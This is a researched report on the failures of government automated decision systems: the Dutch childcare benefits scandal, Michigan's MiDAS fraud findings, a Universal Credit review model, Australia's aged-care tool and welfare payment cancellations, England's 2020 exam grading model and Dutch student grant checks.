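The first row leaves out 100 files in each group, chosen because the parents were recognised victims. The researchers also sampled by outcome, so 146 in 500 is not the rate among everyone the model selected, which was closer to 22%. The comparison still suggests that being selected by the model was no more dangerous than being selected by a non-statistical rule. Both routes led to the same caseworkers and the same all-or-nothing recovery. The researchers did not test whether the model had selected the right people, and equal treatment after selection does not excuse selecting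 people by nationality. The result is also weaker for rent benefit, where the comparison group was unsuitable.

Other victims were harmed by investigations that people started. In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to pursue organisations it suspected of helping others commit fraud, such as childminding agencies. If an agency's paperwork looked poor after a visit, the team had the benefits department stop payments to the agency's customers, who then had to prove their entitlement. One such investigation led to the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Neither of the two government studies gives a full count of the people harmed this way. CAF does not account for all of the remaining nine-tenths of compensated parents, because ordinary checks and the high-payment rule also harmed people.

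The model also influenced the manual investigations. CAF used the scores to check whether a tip-off involved many high-risk claims, though not to choose its cases. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the benefits department's CAF investigations did not use the model, and it corrected this four months later. Officials also discriminated without the model, by searching the records by nationality. In 2014, for example, the benefits department searched for Ghanaian citizens.

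Amnesty International described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal, which fits the later data well. The model directed suspicion at poor and immigrant families, but the ruinous debts came from the recovery rule, which applied no matter how the department had identified the parent.

### What the two parliamentary inquiries found

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the first inquiry's report of December 2020, found that for years parents had stood no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The second inquiry reported in February 2024 on why it had happened. Its official English summary, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), holds all three branches of government responsible. Ministers drafted poor laws and parliament passed them, officials acted unlawfully, and the administrative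 courts ignored devastating results they knew about. The committee also blamed members of parliament and journalists for demanding a tougher line on fraud.

The committee found that the model's designers meant it to find claims likely to contain errors, but that the department confused errors with fraud when using it. A parent's mistake on a form and a deliberate lie could both produce a high score.

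The need to recover costs made the confusion worse. In the summer of 2013 the benefits department agreed a "business case" with the finance ministry's budget inspectors. The department would receive €25 million a year for tighter checks, and the ministries that paid for childcare and rent benefit expected the scheme to save at least its cost in benefits not paid out. The money funded four new teams with about 100 staff that mainly checked claims the model selected. The teams found little fraud, according to the Tweede Kamer committee, but they still had to recover their cost, so they concentrated on finding mistakes.

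Under this arrangement, the department's results looked worse if claimants made fewer mistakes or if the department prevented mistakes earlier, because the measured return fell. In September 2018 the return was below target, and managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on parents with high payments. Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible, told the committee that every group contains some incorrect claims and that corrections in this group were worth more. To carry out some of the checks, managers took staff away from handling objections, and in December they postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay also improved the year's figures by pushing the reversal of wrongful recoveries into the following year.

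An earlier savings target had even less evidence to support it. In 2011 the tax authority estimated that tackling childcare benefit fraud would bring in €10 million a year. The social affairs ministry raised the estimate to €25 million under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry, which needed the total to reach the amount in the coalition's plans. The committee found no evidence for the higher figure.

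An advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner had already criticised the business case in 2020. It wrote that people would call it corruption if an official had to top up his income with the fines he imposed, and that financing an organisation this way produced a moral version of the same thing. The comparison is apt, but the business case alone does not explain the scandal. Large recoveries had begun several years before it, and the court had approved the all-or-nothing rule by 2012. It gave managers a reason to apply that rule to more people and to resist giving up the money it brought in.

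### Compensation and its own errors

In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims. It expected several thousand, but more than 69,000 parents applied. The recovery agency finished assessing them at the end of 2025, and about 44,000 received at least €30,000 each.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these people had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from seven people close to the operation and from internal emails and memos. The agency had accepted the disputed parents because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter. Officials warned from the start that records showed many of these letters had been sent. Ministers and senior officials blocked the use of those records because they assumed the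 records were incomplete or feared that the government would again appear to treat parents unfairly. Government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate.

Paying 20,000 people €30,000 each would cost at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not establish a number without reassessing every file. Its caution has some basis, because the 2024 study of caseworkers' files found that in some procedures the department had sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, although the law required it to wait for a reply. A letter on file may therefore show that a parent knew about the decision, but not that they had a fair chance to prevent it.

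The reporting makes the total of 44,000 a poor measure of how many people the authority wronged, though it does not cast doubt on the harm to the families who lost everything under the all-or-nothing rule. If the figure of 20,000 is right and the model had flagged none of those parents, it would have flagged closer to a fifth than a tenth of the remaining victims, which is still a minority.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

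Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and let it issue many fraud findings without human review until August 2015. MiDAS was mainly a rule-based system that compared what claimants had reported with what employers had filed, and treated a mismatch as a reason to suspect fraud.

Many mismatches had innocent explanations. Claimants reported their earnings by the week, while employers reported wages by the quarter. According to the claimants who sued in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks. This made truthful reports of no earnings look false, as Robodebt's averaging did, but Michigan's system also made a finding about the claimant's honesty.

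After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The questionnaire did not explain why the person was suspected. It often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and they had ten days to respond. The system recorded fraud if they missed the deadline or gave certain answers.

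MiDAS treated a claimant's failure to reply as proof of intent, even though the letter may never have arrived. The agency then demanded the alleged overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money from people's tax refunds and wages, and some claimants first learned of the accusation then.

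The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed about 93% of them. A fuller review, completed in August 2017, overturned 85% of 40,195 automated findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between these rates does not measure exactly what staff involvement achieved, but a 44% reversal rate shows that it was not a reliable safeguard. A reversal meant that the agency could not support the finding of fraud, though some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

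In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit brought by claimants and a trade union, agreeing to review its findings. It refunded about $21 million. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for the harm the seizures had caused. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day the agency took their money, not the day it issued the notice of fraud. In 2022 the court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October.

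### Britain's current trial

Governments still use software to look for wrongful claims. In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help staff choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always make the decision. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said that the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

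This resembles the Dutch system, in which software selected cases for people to decide. Having a person decide is therefore limited reassurance by itself. Much depends on what happens to a claimant who fails to reply, how much the department can recover for an honest mistake, and whether reviewers know why they received a case.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. In 2023, officials told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that a model then in development showed bias but was still at an early stage of learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside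 the UK. Disproportionate flagging is a warning sign, but finding out how many of the people flagged were innocent requires the results of the reviews for each group.

At the 2023 hearing, the MP Jonathan Djanogly said that the department's targeted reviews were finding errors in 30% of cases, the same proportion as random sampling, and asked why it was spending money on them. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate and that he was resisting pressure to go faster. The Administrative Fairness Lab now puts the share of reviews that find a payment error at 21%, which would mean that about four in five people reviewed were being paid correctly. Not all of the errors found are fraud, since the claimant or the department can make an honest mistake.

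The department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion and says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential so that people cannot evade it. Keeping them confidential may be reasonable, but the department could still publish how often the model's selections are wrong, for which groups, and whether those selections are better than a random sample.

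## What happens when staff cannot overrule the system?

British reviewers can close a case when the model flags a correct claim, but staff in two Australian systems could not change what the software did next, even after examining a person's circumstances. The Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much help older people receive at home, became mandatory in November 2025, five years after Robodebt closed. The Targeted Compliance Framework began while Robodebt was running and outlasted it. The law gave aged-care assessors no power to override the tool. Officials handling job seekers' payments under the Framework did have legal discretion, but nobody changed the software or the instructions to let them use it.

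### How the aged-care tool sets funding

An assessor interviews each older person who wants government-funded care at home and enters the answers into the tool. *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reports that the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and combine 11 separately validated assessment instruments.

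Two algorithms then process the answers. One places the person in one of eight funding levels under the Support at Home programme, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. The other sets a priority category reflecting how urgent the need is. *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary by the national auditor (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

Experts supplied the scores by estimating how much support a given set of answers implied. A stronger method would have been to assess many people, record what care they needed, and check whether those who received it did well. Hindustan Times reports that there is no public evidence of such a study.

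Each of the 11 instruments also has an error rate. If each gave the right reading 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95 to the power of 11). Fewer than 43% of funding levels would be wrong, because many errors would cancel out or be too small to change a person's level. But a person placed one level too low loses about A$5,300 to A$20,000 of care a year.

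### Why the government removed the override

The government removed assessors' power to override the funding level, against expert advice. Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people, reports that it did this without consulting care providers or consumer advocates. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were discussing overrides shortly before the new system began. It includes an email of 14 October 2025 headed "Dot points on override" and marked as high importance.

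The government's main argument was consistency. Assessments under the previous arrangements were inconsistent, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*, and the department has since argued that standardisation shares out limited funding fairly. This argument has some merit, because if one assessor overrides generously and another rarely does, two people with the same needs receive different amounts, and someone with a persuasive family may receive more than someone who lives alone.

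However, a fixed formula guarantees only that the same answers produce the same funding level. If one assessor records that a woman needs help to shower and another accepts her assurance that she manages, the formula can give her two different levels. It can also be consistently wrong. If it gives too little weight to dementia, it underfunds everyone who has dementia.

Consistency therefore depends heavily on the assessors. They work for outside organisations that received A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later found that the department's checks on the assessors and their employers were weak. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, the department did not ensure that these organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, and it did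 not verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

People who disagree with their level can ask for a review, and about 800 had done so by April 2026. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered. The share of all assessments that they would change is probably much lower, because people with a good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review. The counts do not distinguish an assessor's wrong answer from a wrong result calculated from correct answers. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have given up, since the process can be stressful and applicants often do not know which scores led to their level.

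### The Ombudsman's findings on aged care

In an investigation published on 26 October 2026, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

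Anderson also found that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". A rules-based formula need not be hard to explain, so the tool was opaque at least partly because the department had not published the rules. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. Anderson welcomed this, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

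Anderson found that the health department had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. The first called for plain-language explanations, open business rules and a way to seek review. The second called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

He criticised the department's legal knowledge more harshly. Orange City Life, a regional Australian publication, quotes him as finding that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. He added that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". If officials did not understand the framework, the missing override is harder to defend as a carefully considered trade-off.

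The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why a Senate hearing was told that the algorithm had never been trialled before it was introduced. Testing the questions does not show that the final formula assigns the right level of funding or that removing the override is safe.

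Orange City Life reports that Anderson considered many of the algorithm's results inappropriate, but he did not test whether they were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. His investigation gives strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, and much weaker evidence about how many people have the wrong level of care.

Other criticism has the same limitation. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, co-payments and higher prices among the causes of older people's faster decline. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee, in its interim report, blamed automated scoring for severe delays in care. But the ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025,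 before the tool became mandatory, so the scoring cannot explain all of the delay.

### The government's response

The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that the people making assessment decisions could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation rather than accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

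A procedure announced in July 2026 will let assessors, in exceptional circumstances, refer a result to the department if they think it is wrong. The government expects the procedure to start in January 2027. Anderson doubted that it would be enough. The assessor who has met the person will still be unable to correct the result, and the procedure's usefulness will depend largely on how the department defines "exceptional".

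Health minister Mark Butler and aged care minister Sam Rae acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right". They announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which is due to be published and presented to parliament in the first half of 2027. Opposition health spokeswoman Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to restore the override, and in November the Senate committee called for the law to allow one.

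Letting assessors override the formula would give the department information it now lacks. If assessors had to record their reasons, and they often raised the level for people with dementia, the department would know which part of the formula to check first. Assessors make mistakes too, so an override would not guarantee better decisions.

### How the job seekers' system lost its discretion

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people in stages. Someone who misses a compulsory task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After three demerits, the company or charity that manages their job search is supposed to check whether their tasks are suitable, and after five, Services Australia checks again. If the tasks still seem suitable, the person enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment,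 so the person goes four weeks without it and has to reapply.

Before each penalty, a Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. After a third failure, if the official recorded that the person had no such excuse, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

The cancellation process followed the law until the amendment of 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may" and so required a second decision, on whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The software had no step for this second decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not make it either, because the agencies had left their procedures unchanged. Adding the step to the software would not have been enough without new instructions for staff.

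The error began with a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which prepared the amendment. DEWR thought the new wording would bring the law closer to existing practice, so it planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers, who had never designed the wording to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy staff understood its effect. Nobody considered what the amendment meant legally for automatic cancellation.

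Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss the changes. When the two agencies met on 27 April, DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

DEWR had an earlier reason for caution, because in April 2020 its IT staff had found a separate fault that kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) explains that the department misjudged the fault's significance because it had paused job seekers' obligations during the pandemic. The department recognised the effect on payments only in July 2023.

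Routine checks could not find the unlawful cancellations. DEWR's tests confirmed that the software followed its business rules, but DEWR could not show the Ombudsman that it had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

As a safeguard, the 2022 Act also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. Staff consulted on a draft in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the head of DEWR postponed the framework so that it would match the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman objected that the department head could have issued it and revised it later. According to DEWR, the framework was still a draft when public consultation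 closed in autumn 2026, more than four years after the Act.

### Ten months to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. By then the software had been cancelling payments unlawfully for 17 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The head of DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
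| September 2024 | Lawyers finalise the advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman |

DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice. It then held meetings and considered drafts, and at one point several months passed without real progress. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. By March 2024, however, the draft advice showed that the problem was highly likely, and he concluded that DEWR should have acted without delay. While the cancellations continued, job seekers bore the risk of DEWR being wrong.

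The delay mattered in practice even though cancellations were fairly rare. DEWR made 985 over about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month. If they were evenly spread, the software cancelled more than 100 payments between the draft advice and the pause. DEWR could have paused cancellations before it had a final legal opinion. It eventually did so in July, two months before the lawyers finished.

### How many people lost payments

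The 985 cancellations affected 964 people. Some press reports give a figure ten times as high. For example, IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports 9,642. The extra digit is most likely the footnote marker "2" that follows 964 in the Ombudsman's report.

Under a different rule, the system cancelled people's payments if they did not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. In September 2025 The Guardian reported an analysis claiming that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally under this rule. The second investigation report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), notes these concerns but does not determine whether the cancellations were lawful. The 964 people are therefore the confirmed victims of one error, and the total for the whole system could be far larger.

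First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service. The software cancelled payments for everyone who reached the final step without an accepted excuse, so the difference probably arose earlier, when people received demerits and officials decided whose excuses to accept. Proper use of the discretion might have reduced the difference. About 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

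By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of the basic unemployment payment, so for most people it seems to have covered little more than the lost income. The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove losses that the government had caused. He recommended that DEWR help them find those records before it made a decision, and that it consider harm other than lost money.

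DEWR resumed cancellations under the four-week rule on 26 October 2026, the day Anderson published his aged-care report. It expects to bring back the remaining paused penalties in early 2027. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. The group says the system cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules now resumed in the year before the pause.

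### Discretion in law and in practice

Aged-care assessors could see that they could no longer override the system as soon as they disagreed with a result. Complaints followed within months, and 21 federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight. Services Australia officials worked with a system that had always cancelled payments automatically, and their instructions gave them no reason to think they now had a choice. This made their lack of discretion much harder to notice, even though it was unlawful, unlike the assessors'.

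The remedies differ too. DEWR could correct its software and instructions without new legislation, because the discretion already existed. The health department can improve its formula and publish its rules, but its assessors cannot replace a result unless parliament changes the law. If it does, the department will also have to add the override to the tool and tell assessors when to use it, two steps that DEWR left out in 2022.

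## How did automated decisions fail pupils and students?

Teachers in England ranked their pupils for the 2020 examination grades, but in most classes a statistical model determined how many of each grade the school received. Like Australia's aged-care assessors, the teachers could not replace a result they thought wrong. The model was dropped four days after its first results came out. In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants used three simple criteria for 13 years to choose which students to investigate for misuse.

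### How the model set a school's grades

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and universities use to select applicants. On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to standardise grades across schools and keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years.

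Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes how teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because, in earlier research, teachers had been good at putting pupils in order but had estimated about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. Except in small classes, the model therefore used the ranking and disregarded the teacher's grades.

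For each grade in each subject, the model applied this formula:

*P* = (1 − *r*)*C* + *r*(*C* + *q* − *p*)

- *P* is the share of this year's pupils at the school who will receive that grade or higher.
- *C* is the share of the school's past pupils who achieved it, over three years for A levels.
- *q* is the share of this year's pupils who would achieve it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results.
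- *p* is the same prediction for the school's past pupils.
- *r* is the fraction of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match to their records. It takes the lower of the fractions for this year's pupils and past pupils.

The formula simplifies to *P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*). It starts from the school's record and adjusts that record only if this year's pupils, as a group, have stronger or weaker earlier results than their predecessors.

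For A levels, *q* and *p* were calculated from GCSE scores. The exam boards divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and calculated how often pupils in each band had achieved each grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of pupils in the top band had achieved an A or higher, compared with 1.1% in the bottom band. The boards then multiplied these rates by the number of pupils a school had in each band and added up the results to get the school's prediction.

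Suppose a school has 30 pupils taking a subject. In the past, 10% of its pupils achieved an A or higher. The national figures predict 15% for this year's pupils and 12% for the earlier ones, and every pupil has a matched record, so *r* is 1. The school's share is then 10% + 15% − 12% = 13%. That is 3.9 pupils out of 30, so the four highest-ranked pupils receive an A or higher. The fifth gets a B, however good that pupil is. Excellent GCSE results would help the fifth pupil only by slightly raising the prediction for the whole class.

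Finally, the exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries nationally. This could change the grade of a pupil close to a boundary without anyone looking at the pupil's work.

The formula also required some schools to have failures. In Ofqual's worked example, the lowest-ranked pupil in a class of 35 is ungraded, whatever grade the teacher submitted, because 4 of the school's 89 past pupils had been ungraded. Likewise, a school's predicted share of A* grades was zero if it had produced none in three years and its new pupils resembled the old ones.

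### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A school's record means little if it rests on a handful of pupils, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by combining the number of pupils this year, *n*, with the number in the historical data, *m*:

*H* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*)

If *H* was below 5, pupils received the grades their teachers had submitted. If it was above 15, the model alone determined the school's share of each grade. Between those limits, Ofqual blended the two. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 in the historical data has an *H* of 12, so Ofqual would give the teachers' distribution a weight of 30% and the model's 70%.

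Keeping teachers' grades for small classes was statistically sensible, but it favoured pupils in those classes because teachers' grades were generous on average. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or higher was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had classes that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

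Results by type of school show who gained:

| Type of school or college | A or higher, 2019 | A or higher, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, probably in part because they tend to teach smaller classes. They also started from a much higher level. Relative to their 2019 results, private schools gained about 11% and comprehensives about 10%, while colleges, which often teach large groups, gained about 1.5%. Ofqual considered such differences normal from year to year. The figures do not separate the effect of class size from changes in the pupils.

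Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would have an advantage. It could have kept the national total down by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided that this would be unfair to their pupils. Pupils in larger classes still had to compete for university places with pupils who had kept their teachers' more generous grades.

### How accurate the grades were

The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000 of 718,276, and raised just over 2%. It lowered about 25,000 results by two grades or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it, but a one-grade difference can decide whether an applicant with a conditional offer gets a university place.

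To validate the model, Ofqual used it to predict the 2019 A-level results and compared the predictions with the grades pupils had actually achieved.

| Subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Music | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

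Even in history, the most predictable subject, the model got about one grade in three wrong. The figures for Italian and German overstate the problem, because many pupils in those subjects were in classes small enough in 2020 to keep their teachers' grades. But the test assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, and any mistakes in ranking would have made the real results less accurate.

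Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams are unreliable too. Two examiners can give the same script different marks, and the model's accuracy was in a similar range to the chance that a pupil receives the grade a senior examiner would have given. But when an examiner makes an error, a second examiner can re-mark what the pupil wrote. A pupil with a wrong calculated grade had no script to re-mark, and the main alternative was to sit the exam in the autumn, after most university courses had begun.

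### Withdrawal after four days

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils instead received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The decision also benefited GCSE pupils, whose results were not due until 20 August.

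Few public bodies have documented a model as thoroughly as Ofqual did, but it published the full method only on results day. In July it had offered schools a short film and a factsheet. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explains that publishing the precise details earlier would have let some schools try to work out their results in advance. If schools could have done that, the model was not too complex to understand. It was opaque before results day mainly because Ofqual kept the details secret, for a reason that had some merit.

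To protect teachers from pressure, Ofqual also told schools not to disclose the grades and rankings they had submitted. Pupils therefore could not know the only part of the calculation that depended on their own work. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted in Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, blamed the lack of transparency for significant distress among thousands of students.

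After Ofqual published the report, most families still lacked the technical knowledge to understand the formula, but even a pupil who understood it would have had little basis for challenging their grade. The fifth pupil got a B because the school had ranked four others higher and too few of its past pupils had achieved an A. A pupil could not rebut either reason by showing good work. Earlier publication would have helped statisticians and schools challenge the method, but it would not have made an individual grade easier to contest.

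### What the statistics regulator found

All four nations of the United Kingdom used statistical models that summer and then abandoned them. The Royal Statistical Society asked for an inquiry after the regulators had to abandon their algorithms over "significant inconsistencies" in the results (*RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*). The Office for Statistics Regulation published the findings in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). The review examined what public bodies could learn and did not judge whether any exam regulator had performed well or badly.

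The Office for Statistics Regulation's first finding concerned the task that ministers had set. The regulators had to predict a grade for every pupil in every subject, maintain national standards and avoid disadvantaging any group. They had a few months, limited data and no earlier attempt to learn from. The Office concluded that a model was always going to struggle to win public confidence under these conditions, and that those involved had placed too little emphasis on the model's limits. It advised anyone commissioning a model to consider whether a model is the right approach.

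Ofqual compared 11 approaches, and in the four A-level subjects for which it published a comparison, none beat the chosen model by more than about two percentage points. A better formula would have helped few pupils. The instruction to keep the national grade distribution stable also meant that if teachers submitted far more top grades than usual, Ofqual had to lower some of them.

The regulators had carried out many checks on groups of pupils, but few people reviewed individual results before release. The regulators relied on appeals to correct mistakes. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought it predictable that the public would object when a calculated grade fell far below a teacher's, and said that checks before results day should have examined such cases. The 25,000 A-level results lowered by two or more grades average about ten per school or college. Checking them in the time available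 would have been hard, but much easier than checking all 281,000 reductions. Appeals were a poor substitute because universities were deciding on results day who had a place.

The review found that the regulators had tested whether attainment gaps between groups would widen, and that the gaps had not widened. Many people still believed that the models had disadvantaged poorer pupils, and the Office for Statistics Regulation considered this belief a key cause of the public's dissatisfaction. The test and the complaint concerned different things, because a model can leave the average gap between rich and poor pupils unchanged and still give an outstanding pupil a grievance by holding them back on the basis of their school's past results.

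The Office for Statistics Regulation also found that too few outside experts had examined the methods, and that public engagement had focused more on how the calculation worked than on how it would affect individuals. It credited the regulators' staff with honesty and integrity, and worried that the episode would lead governments to avoid useful models. In January 2021 the education secretary announced that the next year's grades would rely on "teachers rather than algorithms".

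### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Teachers' grades also had serious faults. If Ofqual had accepted them all, the share of A-level grades at A or higher would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7% in 2020. Between 2018 and 2019 it had changed by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day, but every year some pupils perform worse than that.

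Grade inflation matters because other people rely on grades. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), universities and employers use them to judge what a person knows, and some qualifications serve as a licence to practise a profession. If an A becomes easier to get in one year, pupils from other years who apply for the same jobs are at a disadvantage.

Teachers' grades could also be unfair between pupils in the same year. Schools had no common training in estimating grades and no time to arrange any. A pupil whose school followed the guidance strictly could lose a university place to an equally able pupil whose school was generous. The final decision to award the higher of the two grades preserved that unfairness.

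These are strong reasons for some kind of adjustment, and they explain why a regulator acting in good faith chose one, but they do not justify treating a school's past results as conclusive about its 2020 pupils. An exam board could have asked a school whose grades looked implausibly high for evidence, such as mock exams and coursework, before reducing the grades. This would have been slower and less uniform, and might not have been possible for every subject by August, but it would have let a school show that it had an exceptional pupil.

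### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch agency DUO pays student finance, including a larger grant for students who live away from their parents. A student can cheat by registering at another address while still living at home. From 2010 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to decide which students to check, according to Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, a study DUO commissioned.

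The profile gave each student a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Staff then used further rules to choose whom to visit at home. For example, living in a student house was a reason not to visit, and being registered at an address not meant for housing was a reason to visit. The system was rule-based and used no machine learning.

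None of the criteria mentioned ethnicity, but they affected some groups more than others. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) reports that DUO more often labelled vocational students and students from racialised groups as high risk and selected them for a check. According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority found that students with a non-European migration background scored higher on the criteria.

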